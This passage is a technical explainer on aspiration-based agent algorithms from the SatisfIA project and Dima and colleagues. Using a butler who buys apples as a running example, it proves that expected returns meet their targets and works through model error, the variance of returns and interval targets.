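Keeping the aspiration feasible is not enough. An agent that reset its aspiration to V^min(s′) after every step would always have a feasible aspiration, but it would minimize its expected return from the second step on. The subtraction rule has the opposite weakness, since it subtracts each reward correctly but can produce an aspiration that is out of reach. Dumas illustrates this with a target of 10. In one branch, the first reward is 15, so the new aspiration is −5. The agent can't reach it because it can't undo what it has collected, so it ends with 15. In the other branch, which is equally likely, the first reward is 1, the new aspiration is 9, and the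 agent collects exactly 9 more. The average is therefore 12.5 instead of 10.

To show that the basic algorithm's aspirations are right on average, let W(s, e) be the agent's expected return from state s onwards if it arrives there with aspiration e. Let W(s, a, e) be its expected return if it has chosen action a with action aspiration e and is about to execute it. The proof establishes two claims:

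- For every state s and every e in its feasibility interval, W(s, e) = e.
- For every action a in s and every e in the action's feasibility interval, W(s, a, e) = e.

The claim about states, applied to s₀ and E(s₀), is the theorem. It holds in a terminal state, where the only feasible aspiration is 0 and the agent receives nothing more. Now take a state s and suppose that the claim about states holds for everything that can follow it. For an action a in s with action aspiration e:

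W(s, a, e) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + W(s′, E(s′)) ]  (1)

= Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + E(s′) ]  (2)

= Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · V^min(s′) + λ · V^max(s′) ]  (3)

= (1 − λ) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^min(s′) ] + λ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + V^max(s′) ]  (4)

= (1 − λ) · Q^min(s, a) + λ · Q^max(s, a) = e  (5)

Line 1 averages over the possible next states. Line 2 uses the claim for those states to replace each expected return with the aspiration, and line 3 writes out the rescaling rule. Line 4 splits the reward into shares of 1 − λ and λ, then takes both factors out of the sum. This is valid because λ is the same in every term: the agent computes it from the action alone, before the environment determines the next state. By the Bellman equations, the two sums are Q^min and Q^max. Line 5 follows because λ is defined as the position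 of e between them.

The claim for s itself follows from the choice of p:

W(s, e) = (1 − p) · W(s, a⁻, E(s, a⁻)) + p · W(s, a⁺, E(s, a⁺))

= (1 − p) · E(s, a⁻) + p · E(s, a⁺) = e  (6)

Equation 6 holds for every permitted pair of actions, so it also holds on average if the agent draws the pair at random. Repeating this argument backwards through the environment to s₀ completes the proof.

Dumas's proof works with any lower and upper bounds that satisfy the same recursion, so V^min and V^max need not be the lowest and highest values possible. An agent that takes its intervals from two moderate policies therefore also meets its target exactly, as long as the target lies between the expected returns of those policies. Dima and colleagues extend the proof to several quantities by replacing λ with a linear map between simplices that sends corners to corners. A similar proof covers interval targets.

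Each condition of the theorem enters at a particular point:

| Condition | Where the proof depends on it |
|---|---|
| The target lies in the feasibility interval of s₀ | The agent can find a lower and a higher action, and p and λ lie between 0 and 1 |
| The transition probabilities are correct | The environment draws s′ with its real probabilities in line 1, while the planner computed the Q values in line 5 from the model |
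| The average rewards are correct | Line 1 contains the real rewards, line 5 the model's |
| There are finitely many states and no cycles | The induction can start at the end and reach every state |
| The agent can see the state | The agent looks up the interval of s′ to carry out the rescaling in line 3 |

The rewards only have to be right on average for each transition. If the merchant sometimes adds an extra apple to a pack and equally often leaves one out, the butler's expected return stays the same.

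### When the bus is less reliable than the model

Suppose the planner believes that the bus reaches the market with probability ⅔, but the real probability is ½. The target is 2.5 apples. If the butler takes the bus and arrives in time, it has an aspiration of 3.75 and averages 3.75 apples there. Its real expected return is

½ · 3.75 + ½ · 0 = 1.875,

a quarter less than the order. If the butler instead mixes "stay" and "walk", it walks on 5 days in 6 and buys three apples each time, so it still averages 2.5. The wrong number in the model does no harm because the butler never boards the bus, as it would with any of the other three permitted pairs.

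The proof also gives the size of the error. For each step, take the difference between the real and the modelled probability of every next state, multiply it by the reward plus the next aspiration, and add up the results. For the bus, this gives

(½ − ⅔) · 3.75 + (½ − ⅓) · 0 = −0.625,

which is the gap between 2.5 and 1.875. In a longer episode, the total gap is the expected sum of these one-step errors over the steps that the agent really takes. Reinforcement learning theorists call results of this kind simulation lemmas, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes one that splits the gap step by step into errors in transitions and errors in rewards.

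The choice of candidates therefore affects how robust the agent is, even though every choice is exact when the model is right. The bus can also be the safer plan. If the bus is as reliable as modelled but the butler gets lost on one walk in ten, the bus plan yields 2.5 apples on average and the mixture of staying and walking only 5/6 · 0.9 · 3 = 2.25. A designer who knows which parts of the model are well tested could have the agent prefer actions that rely on those parts. Dima and colleagues mention a criterion that may favour the opposite choice: an agent with an imperfect model might prefer actions from which it expects to learn, which would give a butler unsure about the bus a reason to take it.

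Checking the ends of the state's feasibility interval would not reveal the mistake. With the real probability of ½, the interval for the bus is [1.5, 3] instead of [2, 4], but the interval for home is still [0, 6]. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, compare several standards for judging a learned model. The weakest requires only that the best achievable value be right, and a model can meet it while being arbitrarily wrong about every option except the best. An aspiring agent often uses intermediate options, so it needs a model that gives roughly the right expected return for every policy it might follow, which they call policy-value matching. High average accuracy does not ensure this. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate and still fail on one crucial transition that a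 policy visits repeatedly.

Small errors can also add up. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive a limit on how far the expected return of a fixed policy can differ between a model and the real environment. Suppose that an episode has H steps, that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the rewards are correct. Let ε be the largest sum of absolute errors in the probabilities of the next state. The gap is then at most

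H − (2/ε) · (1 − (1 − ε/2)^H).

The bound also applies to the aspiring agent if its remembered aspiration counts as part of the state. The butler's trip has two steps and at most six apples per step, and ε is ⅙ + ⅙ = ⅓, so the formula allows an error of up to one apple. The actual error was 0.625 apples. Over 100 steps, an ε of only 0.02 allows a gap of about 37 out of a possible 100. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step until it breaks down. If the model assumes it never breaks down, but it really has a 1 per cent chance of failing after each step, it earns about 63 on average instead of 100.

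Rescaling does not correct for such errors, just as it does not correct for luck during an episode. By contrast, a household that adjusts its weekly order to its stock makes up for some of the loss when the butler brings a quarter less than ordered every week. The stock falls to zero before each trip, so the order rises from 21 to 26 apples and the butler brings 19.5 on average. The household is then about 1.5 apples short each week, but it would be more than five short with a fixed order of 21.

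### Cycles and episodes without a deadline

The SatisfIA team remarks that the proof idea also works for environments with cycles or unlimited time, though it then takes some work to check that the expected values are well defined. The conditions have to rule out an agent that puts off its task forever.

Suppose an agent can either pick up one apple, which ends the episode, or wait, which changes nothing and can be repeated forever. The lowest expected return is 0, from always waiting, and the highest is 1, from picking up the apple. With a target of 0.5, the agent is permitted to wait because the interval for waiting, [0, 1], contains 0.5. Its aspiration then stays at 0.5, so it may wait again. An agent that always waits gets a return of 0, even though every aspiration is feasible and consistent with the one before.

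Equations 5 and 6 show only that, after n steps, the target equals the expected rewards so far plus the expected remaining aspiration. In an episode with a deadline, the remaining aspiration is 0 at the end. Without a deadline, the designer must ensure that it shrinks to 0 on average as n grows, and that the expected returns and both ends of each interval are finite.

A chance that the episode ends by itself can be enough to make the expected return exact. If each wait carries a 10 per cent risk that someone else takes the apple, the interval for waiting is [0, 0.9]. The aspiration then grows by a ninth with every successful wait, until waiting can no longer meet it and the agent has to start mixing in the other action. Discounting has a similar effect when rewards are bounded, because an aspiration postponed by n steps counts only γ^n times as much. Dumas's version includes a discount factor,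 but the agent then meets a target for the discounted sum of rewards.

### Targets out of reach

If the household orders 7 apples, the planner can refuse or clip the target to the nearest feasible value, 6. After clipping, the theorem applies to the new target, but the butler must maximize expected return to reach it. A user who sets the target too high therefore gets the kind of agent that aspiration-based methods are supposed to replace. Similarly, clipping a target below V^min(s₀) produces a minimizer.

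Dumas's learning algorithms do this without any warning. When every action's estimated value is below the aspiration, the agent takes the action with the highest value, and when every value is above it, the action with the lowest. In the later variant that takes its bounds from two moderate policies, an agent given too high a target follows the upper of the two policies instead of fully maximizing. For a safety-minded design, rejecting an infeasible target seems the better default, since such a target suggests that the user or the model is mistaken about what is possible.

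### States the agent cannot see

Suppose that each of the market's packs contains three apples on half of all days and one apple on the other half, and that the butler can't look inside before paying. It can buy one or two packs, so its feasibility interval at the market is [3, 6] on three-apple days and [1, 2] on one-apple days. Rescaling would give it a different aspiration for each kind of day, but the butler doesn't know which kind it is, so it can't carry out the calculation in line 3 of the proof.

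The usual remedy is to plan with *belief states*, which are probability distributions over the possible states. When the butler thinks good and bad days are equally likely, one pack is worth 2 apples on average and two packs are worth 4, so the interval for this belief is [2, 4]. With an aspiration of 2.5, the butler buys two packs with probability ¼ and one pack otherwise. It averages 3.75 apples on good days and 1.25 on bad ones, or 2.5 overall.

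The theorem applies to this larger model if the agent's initial beliefs and its probabilities for each observation are correct. The number of belief states may be enormous because different sequences of observations can lead to different beliefs. Lobel and Parr mention the common shortcut of grouping similar beliefs into a finite, approximate MDP. This makes the planner's transition probabilities only approximately right again, so the expected return can miss the target. SatisfIA lists partially observed environments among its possible generalizations, and its general outline in *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* has the agent update its beliefs after each observation.

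### What the theorem guarantees

Dima and colleagues describe their result as a "verifiable guarantee". Without assumptions about the outside world, their result and the SatisfIA theorem apply only to the model. They establish that the expected return meets the target in an environment that behaves as the model predicts. Anyone with the model and the algorithm can check this by arithmetic.

Whether the same statement holds in the real environment depends on how well the model fits it. According to the project's introduction, a real agent will never have a perfect model, but the project assumes a sufficiently good one at first because this makes the design questions easier to study. No proof about the algorithm can remove this dependence on the model, though experience can reveal a bad model. After 100 trips by the unreliable bus, the butler's average would typically lie about three standard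 errors below 2.5, which would be good evidence that something in the model was wrong.

The theorem does not guarantee the return of any single episode, even with a perfect model. By the law of large numbers, the butler's average return over many independent trips gets close to the target, and the number of trips this takes depends on how widely the returns are spread.

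## What determines the spread of returns

The butler with a target of 2.5 apples can mix "stay" and "walk", take the bus, or toss one coin in the morning and then either maximize or minimize all day. All three plans average 2.5 apples, but their daily returns vary by different amounts. The usual measure of this spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance between the return and its mean.

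### Two sources of variance

At any point in an episode, the rewards received so far plus the current aspiration are a running forecast of the return. The forecast starts at E(s₀) and ends at the actual return, because the final aspiration is 0. It can change twice in each step, first when the agent draws one of its two candidates and then when the environment draws the next state and the reward.

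Under the basic algorithm, each change is zero on average, whatever happened before. Changes of this kind are uncorrelated, so the variance of the return is the sum of their expected squares over the whole episode. The agent's draw contributes

p(1 − p) · (E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻))²

and once the agent has settled on an action a, the environment's draw contributes

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + E(s′) − E(s, a))².

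If the reward for a transition is itself random, the environment's part also averages over its possible values.

A designer can influence the agent's part of the spread through the rule for action aspirations, and the environment's part through the rule for the next state's aspiration. The choice of candidates affects both parts.

### Subtracting the reward or rescaling

The subtraction rule sets the next state's aspiration to E(s′) = E(s, a) − r(s, a, s′), so the expected total return stays the same whichever next state occurs. As long as every new aspiration is feasible, randomness in the environment adds nothing to the variance of the return. Decision transformers update their requested return by the same subtraction.

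*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives an example where subtracting the received reward from the aspiration eliminates the spread of returns. An action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can then choose to add either 0 or 1 with certainty. If the target is 1, the remaining aspiration is 1 after a reward of 0 and 0 after a reward of 1, so the agent can always meet it exactly and the return is always 1.

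Rescaling gives a wider spread here because it deducts the average reward of ½ instead of the actual reward. The agent's new aspiration is therefore ½ whichever reward it received, and it chooses its next action by a coin toss. The return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its variance is ½. In a deterministic environment, the two rules are equivalent.

Subtraction fails when chance puts the remaining target out of reach. In Dumas's counterexample, where the target is 10 and first rewards of 15 and 1 are equally likely, the expected return is 12.5 because the agent can't reach the remaining target of −5 after a 15. Suppose that after a 1 the agent can collect either 9 more or nothing. The feasible expected returns for the first action are then [8, 12.5], so rescaling uses λ = (10 − 8) / 4.5 = 4/9. The new aspiration is 0 after a 15 and 4/9 · 9 = 4 after a 1. Both are feasible,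 and the lower aspiration after a 1 offsets the surplus after a 15.

| Rule | Possible returns (probability) | Mean | Variance | Average squared distance from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 15 (1/2), 10 (1/2) | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Rescaling | 15 (1/2), 10 (2/9), 1 (5/18) | 10 | 35 | 35 |

Rescaling corrects the mean by sometimes leaving the agent with a return of 1, so subtraction would be better for a user who wants each return to be near 10.

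The average squared distance of the return from a target equals the variance plus the squared difference between the mean and the target. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* shows how to minimize this distance, or the average absolute distance, with an agent that keeps track of its past rewards. With a target of 2.5, a butler that minimizes the average squared distance would walk to the market and buy three apples every day. It would always miss by half an apple, for an average squared distance of 0.25, whereas no policy with a mean of exactly 2.5 gets below 1.25. But because its errors are always in the same direction, it would have bought 25 apples too many after 50 trips, while the total of the best policy with a mean of 2.5 would typically be off by about eight.

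An agent can also adjust its later aspirations to offset high or low rewards and still meet the target expected return exactly. The general scheme of Dima and colleagues allows any feasible aspirations for the next states, provided that the rewards plus these aspirations average to the action aspiration. In the two-day orchard example with a target of 10 apples, rescaling set the second day's aspiration to 4 regardless of the first day's yield, which gives the return a variance of 22. If the agent instead aims for 2 after a yield of 12 and for 14/3 after a yield of 4, the average aspiration is still ¼ · 2 + ¾ · 14/3 = 4. The expected return therefore remains 10, but the variance falls to 14.

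Fixing the aspirations for all possible next states together takes more computation than rescaling, which computes only the aspiration for the state that occurs. To keep the variance lower, the agent deliberately goes to the poorer row after a lucky first day. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a decision maker who wants low variance may seek losses after unexpectedly large gains. An investor would hardly want that, but someone regulating a temperature would want the agent to correct an overshoot.

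### Clipping or rescaling the action aspirations

The basic algorithm clips the state aspiration to get the action aspirations. It could rescale here as well, so that each action aspiration has the same relative position in the action's interval as the state aspiration has in the state's interval. The SatisfIA team concluded that this variant would avoid extreme actions even better, but would make the return too variable even in very simple environments.

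In the paper's example, an agent can buy zero or one apple a day for two days, and its target is one apple. The intervals on the first day are [0, 1] for buying none and [1, 2] for buying one. Both contain the target, so clipping leaves both action aspirations at 1. The second day's aspiration is the target minus the number of apples bought on the first day, so the agent ends up with exactly one apple whichever action it takes first.

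With rescaling, the action aspirations are 0.5 and 1.5, and the agent chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. The aspiration for the second day is 0.5 either way, so it tosses the coin again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The difference in spread between clipping and rescaling grows in longer episodes. With 100 days and a target of 50, clipping still gives exactly 50 apples, while rescaling leads to 100 coin tosses and a standard deviation of 5.

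Rescaling keeps the agent's aspirations away from the edges of its intervals. For the shopping butler with a target of 2.5, the relative aspiration is 5/12 throughout the day. The action aspirations are 0 for "stay", 2.83 for "bus" and 4.25 for "walk", and the butler always reaches the market with an aspiration of 4.25, well inside [3, 6]. With clipping, a butler that mixes "stay" and "walk" arrives with an aspiration of 3 and has to minimize its expected return from there. But rescaling produces a higher variance in this example, about 5.66 whether the butler pairs "stay" with "walk" or with "bus", compared with at most 4.25 under clipping.

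### Three exact policies for 2.5 apples

SatisfIA's worked example for the shopping trip covers only the averages. The variances in this table are a separate calculation from the same runs, with clipping and rescaling as in the basic algorithm:

| Policy | Possible returns (probability) | Variance from the agent's draws | Variance from the environment | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or walk | 0 (1/6), 3 (5/6) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
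| Bus | 0 (1/3), 3 (1/2), 6 (1/6) | 1.125 | 3.125 | 4.25 |
| One coin toss between maximizing and minimizing | 0 (7/12), 6 (5/12) | 8.75 | 0 | 8.75 |

When the butler mixes "stay" and "walk", its only random draw is between action aspirations of 0 and 3, with p = 5/6, so the variance is 5/36 · 9 = 1.25. This is the smallest variance possible for an average of 2.5 apples, because the butler can bring home only 0, 3 or 6.

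On the bus plan, the butler's first choice is certain. Then the environment moves the forecast from 2.5 either up to 3.75 or down to 0:

⅔ · 1.25² + ⅓ · 2.5² = 3.125.

On the two days in three when the bus arrives in time, the butler also mixes the two purchases, which adds ⅔ · 3/16 · 9 = 1.125. The total is 4.25.

Because of this difference, a household that relies on averages would need 3.4 times as many bus trips as trips under the "stay or walk" plan to estimate the mean return with the same precision, and seven times as many trips with the coin toss.

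The ends of the intervals also affect the variance. Suppose the designer replaces the maximizing policy with a more moderate one that walks to the market and buys one pack. The market's interval then shrinks from [3, 6] to [3, 3], so the butler never buys a second pack. The bus now has the interval [2, 2], and "walk" is the only higher action for a target of 2.5. The butler can combine "walk" with "stay", or with "bus" at probability ½ each. With either pair, it comes home with nothing on one day in six, and the variance is 1.25, the minimum. However, the butler now has to refuse any order for more than three apples on average.

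### Scoring candidates one step ahead

The theorem lets the agent pick its two candidates by any method, so it could pick them to keep the variance low. SatisfIA's simplest attempt is a score that the agent can compute without looking ahead, the squared deviation of the action aspiration from the state aspiration:

SDA(s, a) = (E(s, a) − E(s))² / (V^max(s) − V^min(s))²

The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The action aspiration is the expected return after taking the action, so the agent's random choice between the two candidate actions adds little variance if both have aspirations close to E(s).

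The team advises against always taking the actions with the lowest score. Late in an episode, few actions may have an interval that contains the state aspiration, which would leave little room for other criteria. Many team members also suspect that some randomness makes an agent safer. They propose a soft random choice, in which the agent draws each candidate independently, with probability proportional to

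exp(−β · SDA(s, a)).

The two candidates still have to qualify as a lower and a higher action. At β = 0 the agent ignores the score, and with a large β it almost always picks the lowest-scoring candidate. If β has no natural value, a designer can choose it so that the most likely action is, say, ten times as likely as the least likely one.

For the butler with a target of 2.5, the scores are 0 for the bus, 0.007 for walking and 0.174 for staying at home. The score therefore favours the bus over the pair "stay" and "walk", although the bus has more than three times the variance. Raising β makes things worse:

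| β | Probability of the pair "stay" and "walk" | Variance of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 4.03 |
| very large | almost 0 | almost 4.25 |

The score measures only the agent's own draw in the current step. For "stay" and "walk", that draw is the only source of variance. For the bus, all the variance comes later, from the timetable and the purchase at the market. SatisfIA's post describes the spread of the action aspirations as a lower bound on the variance, but the variance can be high even when this bound is low.

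### Fourteen apples in a week

A deterministic environment adds no variance to the return, so the return has no variance if the agent finds a zero-deviation action in every step. There may be many such actions. In SatisfIA's example of the agent that needs 14 apples in a week and can get up to six a day, every action's interval on the first day contains 14, so every action has a deviation of zero.

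The team tried two further one-step scores that were meant to steer the agent away from extreme behaviour. One penalizes an action aspiration near the edge of the action's interval:

4 · (λ − ½)², where λ = (E(s, a) − Q^min(s, a)) / (Q^max(s, a) − Q^min(s, a)).

The other has the same form but uses the position of the action's expected reward between the lowest and highest expected rewards available in that step.

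With the first score, the agent starts by harvesting as much as it can. The interval for harvesting a apples on the first day is [a − 36, a + 36]. Its midpoint is a, which is closest to 14 when a = 6. The agent harvests six apples again on the second day and two on the third, then rests for the remaining days of the week.

With the reward-based score, the agent does nothing for four days, because a harvest of zero is in the middle of its daily range. On the fifth day, a harvest of zero would leave at most 12 apples within reach, so it harvests two, then six on each of the last two days. Both agents harvest exactly 14 apples, and both have days of maximum effort.

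Adding up the two scores doesn't solve the problem. The team reports that the agent would then harvest six apples on the first day, four on the second, two on the third and one on the fourth. But that calculation uses plain squares, without the scaling in the definitions. With the scaling, the penalty for an extreme harvest dominates early in the week, so the agent harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples on the first five days, then 4 and 5 on the last two, in either order.

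More moderate reference policies help more in this case. Suppose the intervals come from one policy that harvests one apple a day and another that harvests three. With the reward-based score, the agent can now put off harvesting for only two days, because it may not assume that it will harvest more than three apples a day later. Its harvests are 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With the first score, it harvests two apples every day. The midpoint of an action's interval on the first day is now a + 12, which equals 14 for a = 2, and the same calculation gives a = 2 on each following day. This even harvest depends on a fortunate choice of reference policies, since the two together average two apples a day, exactly the pace the target requires.

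The team thinks its scores failed mainly because they account for only one step. It then developed scores that account for later actions, including broader safety scores such as the entropy of the future trajectory.

### Computing the true variance

Dima and colleagues give a recursion for the actual variance. It works with the second moment M, which is the expected square of the return from now on. For a single quantity, it takes the form

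M(s, a, e) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r² + 2r · E(s′) + M(s′, E(s′)) ]

M(s, e) = (1 − p) · M(s, a⁻, E(s, a⁻)) + p · M(s, a⁺, E(s, a⁺))

Var(s, a, e) = M(s, a, e) − e²

where r stands for r(s, a, s′) and M is 0 in a terminal state. The bracket is the expected square of the next reward plus everything that follows. The last line subtracts e² because the expected return is exactly e. On the bus plan, the second moment at the market is ¾ · 9 + ¼ · 36 = 15.75. The ride itself yields no apples, so M for the bus is ⅔ · 15.75 = 10.5, and the variance is 10.5 − 2.5² = 4.25, as before.

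The recursion depends on how the agent will choose its candidates in later states. The basic algorithm samples an action only when the agent reaches a state, so Dima and colleagues provide a version that computes all the action probabilities. If the agent learns its values from experience instead of planning, they expect this to take another round of learning.

The planner also needs M for every aspiration the agent might hold in a state. In the earlier examples, the agent held aspirations of 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 5.25 at the market alone. In a long episode, the number of combinations of state and aspiration can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

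Finding the candidates that minimize the variance is harder still. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in general whether some policy has a given mean and at most a given variance. Their proof uses a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8. With probability ½ the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent goes through the list and must add each number to its return or subtract it. The return can have a mean and a variance of 0 only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, as 3, 5 and 8 do (3 + 5 = 8), and finding such a split is a well-known hard problem. In the basic algorithm, rescaling gives the agent an aspiration of 0 at the start of the list, so choosing the candidates that minimize the variance would require finding the split.

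The problem is easier when rewards are small whole numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis add the total reward so far to the state and use linear programming to find the smallest variance for a given mean. If each reward is between −K and K and the episode has T steps, the total can take at most 2KT + 1 values. For the week of harvesting, the limit is 85. With arbitrary rewards, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with T.

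*Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) also minimizes variance with the mean fixed at any chosen constant, but for discounted problems that go on forever. Xia shows that the policies with the required mean form a decomposable set, which turns the task into an ordinary MDP with a new reward function and discount. Policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy, can then solve it. The list of numbers rules out an equally efficient method for every problem with a deadline, unless P = NP.

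An aspiring agent needs only a rough estimate of the variance. A planner could compute M for a grid of aspirations, such as one in steps of half an apple, and interpolate between them. Errors in M might lead the agent to pick a pair with a larger spread than necessary, but they would not change its expected return because, if the model is right, every permitted pair meets the target exactly.

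## Intervals as targets

An interval target lets the agent's expected return lie anywhere between two numbers. A household that wants about 21 apples might order "21, give or take 2", because it hardly cares whether the butler averages 21 or 21.5. SatisfIA would like to state goals for powerful AI systems this way. Its example is a climate-managing system told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP.

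The team also gives a safety reason for using intervals. Only a small subset of the possible ways to set an agent's action probabilities gives an average of exactly 2.5 apples, and the team worries that policies this precise are unusual and therefore potentially dangerous. An interval allows many more policies. The team also considered replacing the requirement with a soft incentive to get close to the target, but the user would then lose the guarantee about the expected return.

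### Shifting, mixing and rescaling

The state aspiration is now an interval E(s) = [e₁, e₂] inside the state's feasibility interval. For each action, the agent slides this interval up or down until it fits into the action's feasibility interval, moving it no further than necessary. If the action's feasibility interval is narrower than E(s), the agent uses all of it. In symbols, the action aspiration E(s, a) has the width

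w = min( e₂ − e₁, Q^max(s, a) − Q^min(s, a) )

and starts at

min( max( e₁, Q^min(s, a) ), Q^max(s, a) − w ).

For a point target, w is 0 and this is ordinary clipping.

The agent then compares midpoints. Writing m(I) for the midpoint of an interval I, it picks a lower action with m(E(s, a⁻)) ≤ m(E(s)) and a higher action with m(E(s, a⁺)) ≥ m(E(s)), and takes the higher one with probability

p = (m(E(s)) − m(E(s, a⁻))) / (m(E(s, a⁺)) − m(E(s, a⁻))).

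SatisfIA's published formula has a misprint that repeats the lower action, which would make the denominator zero. The version above corrects this by restoring the higher action. If both midpoints equal m(E(s)), any probability works, as before.

After acting, the agent rescales both ends of the action aspiration. It computes each end's relative position λ and finds the points at the same relative positions in the next state's feasibility interval.

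Suppose the household asks the butler for 2 to 3 apples:

| Action | Feasibility interval | Action aspiration | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | [3, 6] | [3, 4] | 3.5 |
| Bus | [2, 4] | [2, 3] | 2.5 |
| Stay | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | 0 |

If the butler picks "stay" and "walk", then

p = (2.5 − 0) / (3.5 − 0) = 5/7.

When it walks, it reaches the market with the aspiration [3, 4], because walking and the market have the same feasibility interval. The midpoint is 3.5, so it buys six apples with probability 1/6 and three otherwise. It averages 3.5 apples per walk and 5/7 · 3.5 = 2.5 apples per day.

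With a point target of 2.5 and the same pair, the butler went to market on 5 days in 6 and had to buy a single pack there. The interval allows either purchase. The average is the same, but the variance of the return rises from 1.25 to about 3.39.

### Why an action aspiration may not be wider

The theorem for intervals closely resembles the one for point targets. If the planner's model is correct and E(s₀) lies within the feasibility interval of s₀, the agent's expected return lies in E(s₀).

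The proof also follows the earlier one, with intervals in place of numbers, but the mixing step needs an extra condition. Suppose the lower action's aspiration has width w⁻ and the higher action's has width w⁺. Mixing them gives an interval with midpoint m(E(s)) and width

(1 − p) · w⁻ + p · w⁺.

Both w⁻ and w⁺ are at most the width of E(s), so the mixture is no wider than E(s). Because the two intervals have the same midpoint, the mixture lies inside E(s). The agent can therefore end up anywhere within either action aspiration and still meet its target on average.

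This would fail without the limit on width. Suppose the butler gave "walk" its whole feasibility interval, [3, 6]. The midpoint would be 4.5 and p would be 5/9, so the mixture with "stay" would average between 1.67 and 3.33 apples. The butler could then buy six apples on every visit and average 3.33, more than the household allowed.

The limit also ensures that the agent can find its two candidates. A target of 5 to 6 apples has a midpoint of 5.5. Walking gets the aspiration [5, 6], which has the same midpoint, so it qualifies as a higher action. If walking got [3, 6] instead, the midpoint would be only 4.5, and no action would qualify.

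The limit does not apply to the next state's aspiration. If the butler takes the bus with the aspiration [2, 3], rescaling gives it [3, 4.5] at the market and [0, 0] after closing time. The market interval is 1.5 times as wide as [2, 3], but the average of the two new intervals, weighted by their probabilities, is still the original aspiration: ⅔ · [3, 4.5] + ⅓ · [0, 0] = [2, 3].

### The expected return is always the midpoint

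The theorem says only that the expected return falls somewhere in the interval, but the algorithm is more exact than that. Let W(s, I) be the agent's expected return from state s onwards if it arrives there with the aspiration interval I. Then, for every feasible I,

W(s, I) = m(I).

In a terminal state, I is [0, 0] and the agent receives nothing more, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds for every state that can follow s. After an action a, the reward plus the lower end of the next aspiration averages to the lower end of E(s, a), by the same calculation as in the point-target proof. The upper ends average out in the same way, and so do the midpoints:

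Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + m(E(s′)) ] = m(E(s, a)).

The expected return after taking a is therefore m(E(s, a)). The choice of p does the rest:

W(s, E(s)) = (1 − p) · m(E(s, a⁻)) + p · m(E(s, a⁺)) = m(E(s)).

Repeating the argument back to s₀ shows that the agent's expected return is the midpoint of the interval the user asked for. Orders for 2 to 3 apples, 1 to 4 apples and exactly 2.5 apples therefore all produce the same average.

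This weakens the safety argument for intervals. An interval makes more policies acceptable, but an agent that mixes by midpoints still picks from the small subset with one particular expected return.

A wider interval can even rule out a sensible plan. With a target of 1 to 4 apples, the bus gets its whole interval [2, 4] as its aspiration. Its midpoint, 3, is above the target's midpoint of 2.5, so the bus no longer qualifies as a lower action. The butler can only pair it with "stay", and must spend one day in six at home. Yet taking the bus every day would average between 2 and 4 apples whatever the butler bought, which is within the target. With the point target of 2.5, the butler could take the bus every day.

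### Favouring one freely chosen action

Dima and colleagues have their agent mix a freely chosen action with a counteracting action, which lies on the other side of the target. The agent gives the freely chosen action the largest probability that keeps the mixture inside E(s), instead of matching midpoints.

Suppose the target is again 2 to 3 apples, and the butler freely picks "walk" and uses "stay" to counteract it. If it walks with probability q, the mixture is q · [3, 4] = [3q, 4q]. The upper end must not exceed 3, so q can be at most ¾. At q = ¾ the mixture is [2.25, 3], which lies within the target.

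Where the butler's average falls in this range now depends on what it buys. It arrives at the market with the aspiration [3, 4]. If its free choice is to buy three apples, it can do so on every visit, and it averages ¾ · 3 = 2.25 apples a day. If its free choice is to buy six, it can do so on one visit in three, which gives an average of 4 apples per visit and 3 a day.

| Free choice | Counteracting action | Probability of the free choice, midpoint rule | Probability of the free choice, largest possible | Expected return under the second rule |
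|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Stay | 5/7 | 3/4 | 2.25 to 3 |
| Stay | Walk | 2/7 | 1/3 | 2 to 2.67 |
| Bus | Not needed | 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

The rule raises the probability only modestly here, but it also removes the odd result for the wider target of 1 to 4 apples. The bus's interval [2, 4] fits inside that target, so the butler can take the bus every day.

Because the agent makes its free choice as likely as it can, the mixture touches the upper edge of the target when that choice is "walk" and the lower edge when it is "stay". The method that picks the free action, such as the scores for moderate behaviour, therefore also influences the expected return. This rule requires the limit on width. If "walk" had the aspiration [3, 6], no probability would work, because the butler would have to walk with a probability of at least ⅔ to average 2 apples in the worst case, and at most ½ to average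 no more than 3 in the best case.

### How intervals shrink

Dima and colleagues also pass the interval on to the next state differently. They rescale only its midpoint, place an interval of the old width around the new midpoint, and shrink it if it doesn't fit within the feasible range. If the butler takes the bus with the aspiration [2, 3], the midpoint of 2.5 becomes 3.75 at the market, so the new aspiration is [3.25, 4.25]. After closing time, the only feasible value is 0, so the interval shrinks to that point.

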